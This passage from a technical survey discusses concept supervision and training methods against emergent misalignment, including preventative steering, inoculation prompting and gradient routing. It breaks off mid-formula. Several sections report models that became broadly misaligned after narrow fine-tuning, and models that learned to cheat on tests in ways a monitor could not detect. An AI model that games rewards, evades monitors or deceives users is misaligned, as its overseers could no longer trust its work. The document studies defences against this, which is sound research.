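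Distillation passes the information on through a teacher's answers. TRAM, short for "transfer and marginalize", passes it through shared weights, which makes it closer to a concept head. Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, put two heads on one encoder. Both predict the label, but only one of them also receives the privileged information $a$, and only that head's gradient updates the encoder. The developer then deploys the other head, which has learned to approximate an average over the missing information:

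$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x).$$

Suppose $a$ is the identity of the person who labelled a photograph. For one picture of a cat, careful annotators answer "cat" 98% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. If the careless annotator supplies a tenth of the labels, the expected share of "cat" labels is $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.892$. The privileged head can use $a$ to account for the careless annotator's wrong labels, so training pushes the encoder less strongly toward image features that would explain them.

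On small photographs with labels from individual annotators, TRAM raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.1%. On a large image collection that Collier and colleagues relabelled with 16 existing models and one random labeller, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.5%. Their third test, detecting seven kinds of toxicity in online comments, used the privileged information most like concepts. It consisted of 24 attributes that people had identified in each comment, such as "female" or "Christian". Average accuracy rose from 97.8% to 98.2%. A simpler model that used the attributes in training and received zeros in their place at inference also reached 98.2%, so TRAM's second head added little to accuracy on this task.

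A more informative signal can make the model worse. Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) found in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* that methods using privileged information often do worse than ordinary training when that information predicts the label too well. A plausible reason is that the privileged head can then predict the label from the privileged information $a$ alone, which leaves the encoder with little to learn. A concept head avoids this problem because the concepts are its target, not its input.

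### Gains with another cause

Even when a model trained with extra information does better, the information may not be the reason. Provodin and colleagues repeated the first simulation in the table with more data. The distilled student stayed at 95%, while the student trained without the teacher rose from 87% with 200 examples to 95% with 2,000. The teacher therefore helped, but only when data were scarce. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also reported a gain on handwritten digits after 50 passes through the data, but it disappeared when all the models trained for longer.

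Their check on TRAM is more damaging, because TRAM performed just as well when they replaced all the privileged information in one of Collier and colleagues' synthetic tasks with zeros. The benefit in that task came from having two heads. On four real datasets, covering online purchases, heart disease, asteroids, and smoking and drinking, neither TRAM nor generalized distillation improved on ordinary training, although the teacher with access to the extra information did better each time.

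The same question has come up with language models, where the privileged information may be a stronger model's tool calls, as in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), or the worked solution to a problem. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, studied worked solutions in mathematics. The student writes an answer and learns to match the next-token probabilities given by a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the same model that also sees the solution. On problems that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed twelve times, seeing the solution raised the teacher's success rate from zero to 58.6%.

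Yet the students did better with teachers that had never seen a solution, by 15.2 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion one. For the smallest model the difference was 1.4 points, which could be chance. The large gains appeared when the teacher used its extended "thinking" mode and the student answered without it, so the student apparently learned from that mode rather than from the solutions. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also found that giving the teacher more detailed information did not necessarily train a better student.

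None of these experiments used a concept layer, but they suggest that a fair test of concept supervision needs a control that keeps the extra head and the extra training and removes only the correct concept labels. At least one study has such a control.

### How concepts can rule out bad solutions

Li, Zia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, trained image networks with concept heads on their middle layers. They start from a toy network with a single number in the middle:

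$$z = \max(0,\, w_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = \max(0,\, w_2 z + b_2).$$

The true rule is $z = \max(0, 3x-2)$ and $y = \max(0, z-7)$. For training inputs 1, 2 and 3, $y$ is always 0. Another network, with $z = \max(0, x-1)$ and $y = \max(0, 3z-10)$, also gives 0 on all three. On inputs 4 and 5 the true rule gives 3 and 6, but the second network gives 0 and 2. Nothing in the training answers tells the two apart. Labels for the middle value would, since the true rule gives $z = 1, 4, 7$ and the other network $0, 1, 2$. (The values printed in the paper are 0, 0 and 1, which do not match its own weights.)

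The general argument has the same form. Let $H$ be the set of networks that fit the training data and $F$ the part of $H$ that also does well on new data. If training were equally likely to end at any member of $H$, the chance of a good network would be

$$P = \frac{\mu(F)}{\mu(H)},$$

where $\mu$ measures the size of a set. A concept loss at a middle layer discards the members of $H$ that get the concept wrong. If $F$ is a tenth of $H$, and the concept discards half of $H$ without touching $F$, then $P$ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

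Li and colleagues assume that the concept follows from the answer, as "container" follows from "cup". If the concept head sits at the same layer as the main output, any network that gets the answer right can compute the concept from it, so training on the concept rules out none of these networks. At a suitable earlier layer, it may rule some out. Their proof shows only that such a layer exists and that $P$ does not fall there. It also assumes that training is equally likely to reach any solution that fits, which is not true of real training.

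The experiments fit the argument fairly well. They used small photographs in 100 classes, with 20 broader groups as the concept. The error was 23.31% without the concept and 22.46% with it at layer 16 of 20. Placing the concept at the last layer made almost no difference, with an error of 23.26%. Replacing the broader groups with random ones raised the error to 27.53%, so the content of the concept clearly mattered. The work on privileged information often lacked this control.

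The effect was larger when the test images differed from the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on computer-generated pictures of cars and tested it on real photographs, where it had to locate 36 points such as the corners of the windscreen. The concepts were the car's orientation, which points were visible, and their 3D positions. When all the concepts were trained at the last layer, the network placed 80.6% of points correctly. Training them at different depths, with orientation the shallowest and position the deepest, raised this to 85.0%, while reversing the order lowered it to 25.6%.

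The bird results of Koh and colleagues do not quite fit this argument. Their concept head reduced errors even though it was at the last layer and every bird of a species had the same attribute labels, so the concepts followed exactly from the answer. The argument predicts no benefit in that case. One possible explanation is that a simple head can only read what the layer already makes easy to read, whereas the argument sets no limit on what the head can compute from the answer. Another is that the concept gradient changed which solution training reached, even if it did not rule any out. The labels contained no information beyond the species, so the improvement must have come from how the network learned.

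### Encoding a concept is not the same as using it

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels. Let the concept $s$ be the animal's shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and $b$ the background (+1 for pasture, −1 for desert). In every training photograph with a task label $y$, cows stand on pasture and camels in the desert, so $s = b = y$. A few other photographs show cows in the desert or camels on pasture, and have a shape label but no task label. Without them, the concept labels could not separate shape from background either.

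Suppose first that the encoder has a single unit, $h = us + vb$, and that $h$ has to equal the shape label. The ordinary photographs require $u + v = 1$ and the unusual ones $u - v = 1$, so $u = 1$ and $v = 0$. The main output depends only on $h$, which now equals the shape, so the network has to use shape for the task.

Now give the encoder two units, $h_1 = s$ and $h_2 = 3b$, where the background has the stronger signal because it fills more of the picture. The concept head reads $h_1$ and is always right. The main output is $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$, and any weights with $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$ fit every task label. If the encoder stays fixed and the output weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error moves them in proportion to the signals, and ends at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$. For a cow in the desert, the output is

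$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.8,$$

which means "camel". The concept head still reports a cow. Anyone who measured how well the network had learned the concept would find a perfect score.

Real networks have far more than two units, and theory suggests that this matters. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) prove that when several linear tasks share a layer with at least as many units as there are tasks, each task can keep exactly the solution it would have found alone. They conclude that developers must limit the shared layer's size for anything to transfer, but that too tight a limit makes the tasks interfere. For the tight case, Khan's work shows that the information a shared layer holds about each label, summed over all labels, cannot exceed the layer's capacity plus the overlap between the labels. With a capacity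 of one bit and two unrelated yes-or-no labels, the total is at most one bit. If the labels always agree, the same bit counts for both, so the total can be two. A narrow encoder can therefore serve both the task and the concept when they overlap, but otherwise it loses information about at least one of them.

Networks trained on real images also encode things that they don't rely on. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that networks that appeared to depend heavily on backgrounds, and failed when the background was unusual, had still learned the features of the objects well. Retraining just the last layer was enough to reduce their dependence on the background. Conversely, *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks keep misleading features, and the last-layer weights on them, after learning the right ones. In language models, probes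 can read properties that the task does not need, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed with synthetic tests.

A concept head encourages the encoder to represent the concept but doesn't require the main output to use it. A full bottleneck forces the main output to use the concept activations while the bottleneck is in place, provided that no other information leaks into the shape activation. In the example, only $h_1$ would get through, and the weights would be $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$.

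The effect of removing this bottleneck depends on how the developer does it. If she connects the output to both units, keeps those weights and continues training with the squared error, nothing changes, because the network already makes no errors on the training photographs and the gradient is zero. The usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, so with that loss the background weight would slowly grow. If she trains new output weights from zero to imitate the old model on the same photographs, they end at 0.1 and 0.3, and the model again classifies the cow in the desert as a camel.

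## How do temporary changes to concept activations alter what a language model learns?

Fine-tuning data for a language model can fit more than one rule, just as the photographs of cows and camels did. Examples of insecure code fit both "write code with security holes" and "be an assistant that deceives users". A developer can influence which rule the model learns by adding something during training and removing it afterwards. The addition may be a single concept direction, a prompt or a set of extra weights, none of which is a full concept bottleneck.

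### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave much more broadly, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant always answered coding requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. On questions unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained none of these behaviors (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

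According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational version is the more interesting control, because the assistant's code is still insecure. What differs is that the conversation now contains an innocent explanation for it. (The control is not perfectly clean, since Dubiński and colleagues later got misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 trained this way by adding cues from the training prompts to the questions.)

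Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some emergent misalignment after fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after fine-tuning it on popular tastes. They suggest that the model treats the odd answers as signs of a malign character and shifts toward that character in general. If so, anything else that accounts for the answers during training should reduce the shift.

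### Preventative steering

Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering, a method from a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, who call a trait's direction a persona vector. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues also used the method in *Shifting the Gradient* (2026).

1. Instruct a language model to answer questions in the unwanted character, for example as an evil assistant. Have a second model judge the answers, and keep those that show the trait.
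2. Collect answers in the opposite character in the same way.
3. Run the model that is to be fine-tuned on both sets, and average its hidden states over all the tokens of the answers.
4. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction, $v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{anti-trait}}$.
5. During fine-tuning, replace the hidden state $h$ at one layer with $h + \epsilon v$ at every token.
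6. After fine-tuning, stop adding $v$.

Each layer has its own $v$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends the layer at which steering has the strongest effect.

Step 5 pushes the model *toward* the trait during training so that the weights change less to produce it. Leaving the vector in at inference would defeat the purpose, because the deployed model would behave much as the training examples do.

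Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either mildly or extremely evil answers. In one of the more extreme examples, the user asks how to help someone become open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolation. The fine-tuned models answered 20 new questions ten times each, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for evil from 0 to 100. On the extreme data, the average score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with $\epsilon = 2$. On the milder data, the averages were 34.3 and 1.3.

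Other vectors gave little protection. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place, and the direction for sycophancy left 95%. The protection therefore depended on what the direction represented, rather than on simply disturbing the activations.

The method also suppressed traits that the developer might want to keep. In another version of the data, every evil answer was in capital letters. The share of capitals in the model's answers was 99.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 50.8% with steering at $\epsilon = 2$. Raising the steering strength to 9 reduced the evil score to 2.8, but at strengths of 3 and above the model no longer learned to write in capitals.

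All these training examples were openly evil, so the experiment shows that steering can stop a model from carrying a trait over to new questions. It does not test whether steering can prevent kinds of misconduct that were absent from the examples.

### A version with one number

A toy model with a single weight makes the logic easier to follow. Suppose the training examples fit best when the trait is at level 10. The weights supply $b$, steering supplies $s$, and the loss is

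$$L = (b + s - 10)^2.$$

The gradient with respect to $b$ is $2(b + s - 10)$, which is zero when $b = 10 - s$. Starting from $b = 0$, training gives:

| Steering $s$ | Loss before training | $b$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 16 | −4 |

While steering is on, all four trained models show the trait at level 10. Once it is off, the trait level is just $b$. With $s = 6$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $b$ by 0.8. With $s = 14$, the total starts above 10, so the first step lowers $b$ by 0.8, and training on examples of the trait removes it.

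Grant and colleagues looked for this reversal in the real network. They measured the cosine between $v$ and the direction in which training would move the hidden states, where a positive value means a push toward evil. The cosine was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with it. After training with steering, once the vector was removed, the model's hidden states were 7.0 lower along the evil direction than the original model's, while ordinary fine-tuning raised them by 5.7. Their setting was therefore closer to $s = 14$ than to $s = 6$.

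Overshooting should also remove a trait that the model already has, since $b$ ends at −4 whether it starts at 0 or at 10. Consistent with this, Grant and colleagues first trained a model to an evil score of 34.3, and further training on evil data with steering lowered the score to 2.1.

If the examples fit best at level 0, the toy model predicts that steering drives $b$ below zero. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi ran a similar test in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), steering a model while fine-tuning it on harmless medical answers. The model's scores for sycophancy and hallucination started above zero and fell to about zero.

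The loss follows the toy model as well. In the table, the loss before training is lowest at the value of $s$ where the gradient changes sign. By the chain rule, the same holds for any network in which one vector is added at every token:

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot v.$$

In the Qwen model the loss was lowest at $\epsilon = 0.75$, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75.

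### Where the analogy breaks

In the toy model, the setting with the lowest loss also leaves $b$ at exactly zero. In the real model, the loss was lowest at an $\epsilon$ below 1, but the evil score was still 63.3 at $\epsilon = 1$ and kept falling as stronger steering increased the loss.

One reason is that a network has many ways to learn a trait. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model without steering but removed the gradient's component along $v$ at every layer and token. The model still reached an evil score of 89.6, compared with 90.0 with the full gradient, so learning the trait did not depend on that direction alone.

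The direction does matter, though. When they forced that part of the gradient to point away from evil, training on evil data produced a score of only 0.5. When they forced it to point toward evil, training on normal data produced a score of 97.7. These runs lasted one pass through the data, and forcing that part toward evil made the answers much less coherent, so the results show the direction of the effect but little about its size.

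A reversed gradient also doesn't guarantee protection. In the same Qwen model, steering with the hallucination direction shifted the gradient strongly, but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score after steering was still 55.8. The cosine takes little computation and is available before any fine-tuning, so it is a useful first check on a vector, but at least one vector that passed this check gave little protection.

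The toy model also has only one trait, whereas a direction in a real network may affect several kinds of behaviour. Tang and colleagues checked this by testing whether their fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data without steering, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 61% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data. Steering with the hallucination direction at full strength cut the 61% to 22%. It also cut the rate from 72% to 4% in one Qwen model and from 91% to 6% in another.

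A direction meant to prevent hallucination mostly restored refusals, while the models still hallucinated at a rate of 70% or more. Most of the change in refusals came at low strengths, where hallucination was still above 96%. This side effect was beneficial but unintended, and it was not uniform. On a different set of unsafe prompts, the two Qwen models still complied roughly 25–43% of the time. The sycophancy direction had smaller effects, which went both ways. Llama's rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance with the other set fell slightly. Since each figure comes from one training run, small differences like these may be noise.

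### Preventative steering against steering at inference

Chen and Arditi compared preventative steering with subtracting the direction at inference, on a task where the unwanted trait is a by-product of a legitimate goal. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events that happened after its training data ended, each in 20 question-and-answer forms. A true fact missing from a model's training data is hard for the model to distinguish from an invented one, so training it to state the new facts may also teach it to make things up.

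Before fine-tuning, the model got about 6% of the new facts right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also increased hallucination. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% with subtraction at inference and to 79% with preventative steering.

Preventative steering also preserved general ability better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, steering at inference lowered accuracy substantially, while preventative steering left it about the same. Tang and colleagues found similar results for preventative steering, with changes of at most 2.1 points as they varied its strength. Steering at inference probably lowers accuracy because subtraction moves every hidden state away from the values that the later layers learned to handle. Preventative steering causes that disturbance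 during fine-tuning, when the weights can still adapt, and removes it before anyone uses the model.

Subtraction can suppress a trait more completely than preventative steering, but the results don't establish which method is stronger because the test conditions differed. Tang and colleagues applied subtraction to the original models, which showed the traits at rates of 4–34%, and it brought both traits below 6% on every model. Preventative steering was tested during fine-tuning on data that taught the traits.

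### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that uses an idea already present in the educational version of the insecure code. Tan and colleagues add a sentence calling for the unwanted trait to each training example, fine-tune as usual, and drop the sentence afterwards. The method doesn't need access to the hidden states, so they could use it on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

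In the first test, every training example was a school mathematics problem with an answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they began with a sentence about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

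Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, or the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. A prompt that resembled a successful one but didn't mention the fault gave no protection, so the content again mattered.

In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. When they then trained the model on capitalised Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as the direct instruction, even though it doesn't mention a language. A similar association between "Alice" and capitals had a weaker effect. The prompt's effect apparently depends on what outputs it leads the model to predict.

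Grant and colleagues compared a prompt with a vector on the evil data. For a fair comparison, they chose strengths at which both methods interfered about equally with learning the capitals. They gave each training example one of three prompts at random.

| | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after milder data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil score after extreme data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
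| Share of capitals learned | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Loss on evil examples before training | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Push along the evil direction before training | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |

The evil scores are nearly the same, but the two methods seem to work differently inside the model. The prompts made the evil examples easier to predict, as one would expect if they explain the evil away, and the push toward evil shrank almost to zero without reversing. This corresponds to a value of $s$ a little below 10 in the toy model. The comparison is limited, because deleting the gradient along the evil direction did not weaken the prompts' protection at all, so the prompts must work mainly through other directions.

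Without a reversed push, there is little reason to expect a prompt to remove a trait that the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already evil model on the extreme data, steering left it 61.0 points less evil than training without protection, while the prompts left it only 0.7 points less evil. One fixed prompt works better than three in rotation. Sycophancy averaged 5.6 across nine prompts that were each used alone, compared with 41.1 for the three in rotation and 94.1 without protection. Even a fixed prompt reduced an existing trait only modestly.

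Inoculation prompting has the best evidence from practical use. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production training at Anthropic, where the misalignment came from models that had learned to cheat for reward. However, the trait may stay in the weights after the prompt is removed, since Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts of a similar form can bring the misconduct back.

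### Training the unwanted trait into a removable part

A prompt can only elicit behavior that the model can produce and won't refuse. Models with safety training refuse to write hate speech, for example, so a prompt that asks for it during training does not account for hate speech in the training data. Riché and colleagues get around this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and keep it attached while a second adapter learns the real task. They then remove the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

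In one test, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a cipher it did not know. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. With the inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher, even though that training contained no unenciphered French words. An inoculation prompt could not prevent the model from learning the cipher.

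Another experiment used extreme-sports advice that causes emergent misalignment, translated into French. The first adapter was trained on ordinary chat data rewritten to be malign. After it was discarded, the model spoke French about as well as one trained with an inoculation prompt and was less misaligned. The sports advice did not contain the broader misconduct, so this test is closer to the unseen behaviours that matter most. Over nine such tests in five families of models, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but it also suppressed more of the wanted ones than prompts or preventative steering did. The uncertainty is wide enough that this ranking could change.

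Gradient routing, an older method, trains the removable part during the main training instead of preparing it in advance. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes the language-model version in three steps, called expand, route and ablate. First, the developer adds extra units to some layers. During training, the whole model makes predictions on examples labelled as unwanted, but the gradient from those examples mainly or only updates the extra units. After training, the developer deletes the extra units.

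Training on labelled examples of a trait, rather than leaving them out, helps when other examples of the trait are unlabelled. Let $a$ be the trait level that the extra units supply and $b$ the level that the rest of the model supplies, so that the loss is $(a + b - 10)^2$. Suppose the labelled examples have already raised $a$ to 8 while $b$ is still 0. Unlabelled examples then raise both equally until the sum is 10, with $a$ at 9 and $b$ at 1. Deleting the extra units leaves a trait level of 1. If the developer had discarded the labelled examples and trained on the rest without extra units, $b$ would have reached 10. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

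One test of gradient routing used a small model trained on children's stories and aimed to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering out the labelled stories did, though it also made the model somewhat worse at other stories. A rival design, which kept the unwanted material in separate units that took no part in predicting unlabelled stories, failed unless every forest story was labelled. This fits the explanation, because units can't absorb an error in a prediction they don't contribute to.

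Deletion can badly damage the rest of the model. In a larger model of 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the extra part made the model worse at ordinary text than at biology text, and they had to repair it with a little more training on ordinary text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by switching the removable part off on some of the ordinary text during training, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. At a given level of general knowledge, it ended up worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. The method used about 5% more computation.

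Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unwanted knowledge remains when some of the text is unlabelled. They tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model while leaving 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen fewer than a million tokens of it. In tests with models of 8 to 64 million parameters, larger ones retained less from the unlabelled text, but all are tiny by current standards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies similar masks to models already made up of many expert networks, to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

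Most of these experiments remove knowledge, but *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes a behavior, cheating in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return a test with each solution. It could cheat by returning a test that any solution would pass, which a monitor always detected, or in subtler ways that the monitor never detected.

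Penalising detected cheating taught the model to cheat undetectably on about 26% of problems. Ward and colleagues instead used the monitor only to decide which weights to update. The model cheated on up to 38% of problems while the removable adapter was attached, and on almost none after they deleted it. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than it had before training. Deleting an adapter without first routing anything to it left the cheating rate at 22%. In their tests on the same puzzles, preventative steering and inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

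A second test used a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on records of coding work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. The fine-tuned model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when instructed to. Given the same instruction, the original model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated about 30% of the time. Without the instruction, nearly every method, including the version without routing, kept the rate below about 5%, so the benefit of routing appeared only when the model was told to cheat.

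Ward and colleagues are unsure why the method works. In the puzzles, training may have put little pressure on the model to discover subtle cheating because obvious cheating was already rewarded. That cannot explain the coding result, where the examples were fixed in advance. Absorption could explain it, but Ward and colleagues looked in small models for the separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had found, and did not clearly find it.

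## Does concept training carry over to behaviours not seen in training?

Ward and colleagues' coding model never cheated on 99 new tasks, but cheating on coding tasks was exactly what its training records contained. That counts as generalisation, though of a fairly modest kind, and researchers use the same word for at least four different tests. Suppose a developer trains an assistant not to flatter people, using concept labels for flattery:

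| Test | What changes after training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs of a known kind | Only the particular inputs | The assistant comments on essays that were not in its training data |
| A broken correlation | A pattern that held throughout training stops holding | All the flattering answers in training were long, but now short answers can flatter too |
| A new combination | Concepts that occurred apart now occur together, or the reverse | Training included French and it included flattery, but never flattery in French |
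| An unseen behaviour | The kind of conduct | A user asks whether the assistant ran a test that it skipped, and no training example or label concerned lying |

Success on new essays is weak evidence about whether an assistant will lie. Nobody seems to have published the direct test yet, which would be to remove a full concept bottleneck from a trained language model and then measure behaviours, such as lying, that were not seen in training.

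### New inputs of a known kind

Concept labels can help here, especially when examples are scarce. Koh and colleagues found that a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the knee data graded X-rays about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. They found no comparable reduction in the data needed for the bird task.

They also analysed a simple case in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of the $d$ numbers in the input, and the answer is a noisy linear function of the $k$ concepts. As the number of training examples grows, the error that remains because of limited data obeys

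$$\frac{\text{excess error with an independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without one}} \le 1 - q\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big),$$

where $q$ is the share of the total noise (measured as variance) that is in the answers and not in the concepts. With 1,000 input numbers, 10 concepts and ten times as much noise in the answers as in the concepts, $q$ is $10/11$ and the ratio is at most $1 - \frac{10}{11} \times 0.99 = 0.1$. Since both steps are linear, a developer could fold them into one matrix and keep the whole advantage with no concept layer left. But the analysis assumes that the concepts capture everything in the input that matters for the answer, which is rarely true.

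*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* tested hybrid models, which combine concepts with other information. In one design, a side channel skips the concept layer. In another, the network predicts different concepts at different depths, and the output layer receives all of them along with the last hidden layer. On synthetic pictures of two shapes, with nine concepts such as colour and only 50 to 250 images per class for training and validation, the hybrid models were generally more accurate than both an ordinary bottleneck and a plain image network.

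The hybrid models also did best on birds, which is harder to explain because none of the models learned the bird concepts. For about half of the test photographs, at least 15 of the 112 concept predictions were wrong, which is roughly what guessing would give when most attributes are absent. Correct concept predictions therefore can't account for the gain. The labels may have changed the training in some other way, or the extra connections alone may have helped. A comparison with scrambled labels would have distinguished between these explanations. All the hybrid models also kept their concept layers at inference, so these results don't test the effect of removing them.

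### A concept loss in a language model

The closest experiment in language models changes the training loss, so there is no bottleneck to remove at inference. In ordinary training, a model that sees "this sticker can be" gets credit only for the word that came next in the text, such as "placed", even if "attached" or "put" would mean much the same. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) gave credit for any word in a set of synonyms, which they treated as a concept.

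To build the sets, they took the model's 100 likeliest next tokens at each noun, verb or adjective that formed a single token. They kept up to ten whose internal representations were close to that of the original word. In a second version, an instruction-tuned variant of the model chose the synonyms. If $S$ is the preceding text and $T^*$ the set, including the original word, the concept loss is

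$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\log \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t \mid S).$$

If the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.2, and "attached" and "put" 0.15 each, the ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$, while the concept loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. Training on the concept loss raises the probability of the whole set without forcing the model to choose "placed" over the others. All other tokens keep the ordinary loss.

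Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 short web passages. Their main test compared how similar a model's representations of two sentences are with how similar people rated the sentences. The scores below are rank correlations multiplied by 100, for three of the models and the first way of building the sets.

| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 3 1.7B | Falcon 3 7B |
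|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 42.5 | 48.6 |
| Ordinary loss, same text | 54.2 | 44.2 | 49.0 |
| Concept loss | 55.1 | 48.5 | 50.4 |
| Concept loss with random words in the sets | 46.8 | 18.9 | 41.7 |

Across all nine models, the concept loss beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 to 4.3 points, with a median of 1.4. Random sets lowered the scores even at a quarter of the weight, so the meaning of the sets mattered. Ordinary training on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in also did worse on this test, as did ordinary training with extra weight on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The concept loss brought small gains on multiple-choice science questions and none on common-sense questions. It also left the models slightly worse at predicting text overall than ordinary fine-tuning did.

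Applying the concept loss to one word per passage worked about as well as applying it to every eligible word, and using a quarter of the passages worked about as well as using all of them. This suggests that the loss adjusts the model's representations in a general way and teaches the model little about particular synonyms.

The gain also disappeared after further training aimed at the same ability. Zhang and colleagues froze each model and trained a small adapter on 50,000 examples to give sentences with related meanings similar representations. Afterwards, the Qwen model from the table scored about 80 whether its earlier fine-tuning had used the ordinary loss, the concept loss or random sets. A concept signal in the weights can therefore stop making a measurable difference even when those weights don't change. This is a demanding test, though, and later training on something unrelated might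 preserve more of the effect.

These tests measure how well a model represents meaning and answers questions. Zhang and colleagues did not examine what the models do when they write freely, so the results are not evidence of how the models behave.

### Deciding which concepts preference data may teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied model behaviour using preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, trains a model to favour the chosen answers. Those answers may differ from the rejected ones in ways nobody meant to reward, such as containing more emoji.

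Bhalla and colleagues looked for such differences before training by using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They grouped related features and compared their activity on chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data. The predicted changes in its answers matched the actual changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, $R^2$ was 0.58.

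They also tried to stop the model from learning some of these concepts. Their argument starts from a known result about training with a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The best model for that goal is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

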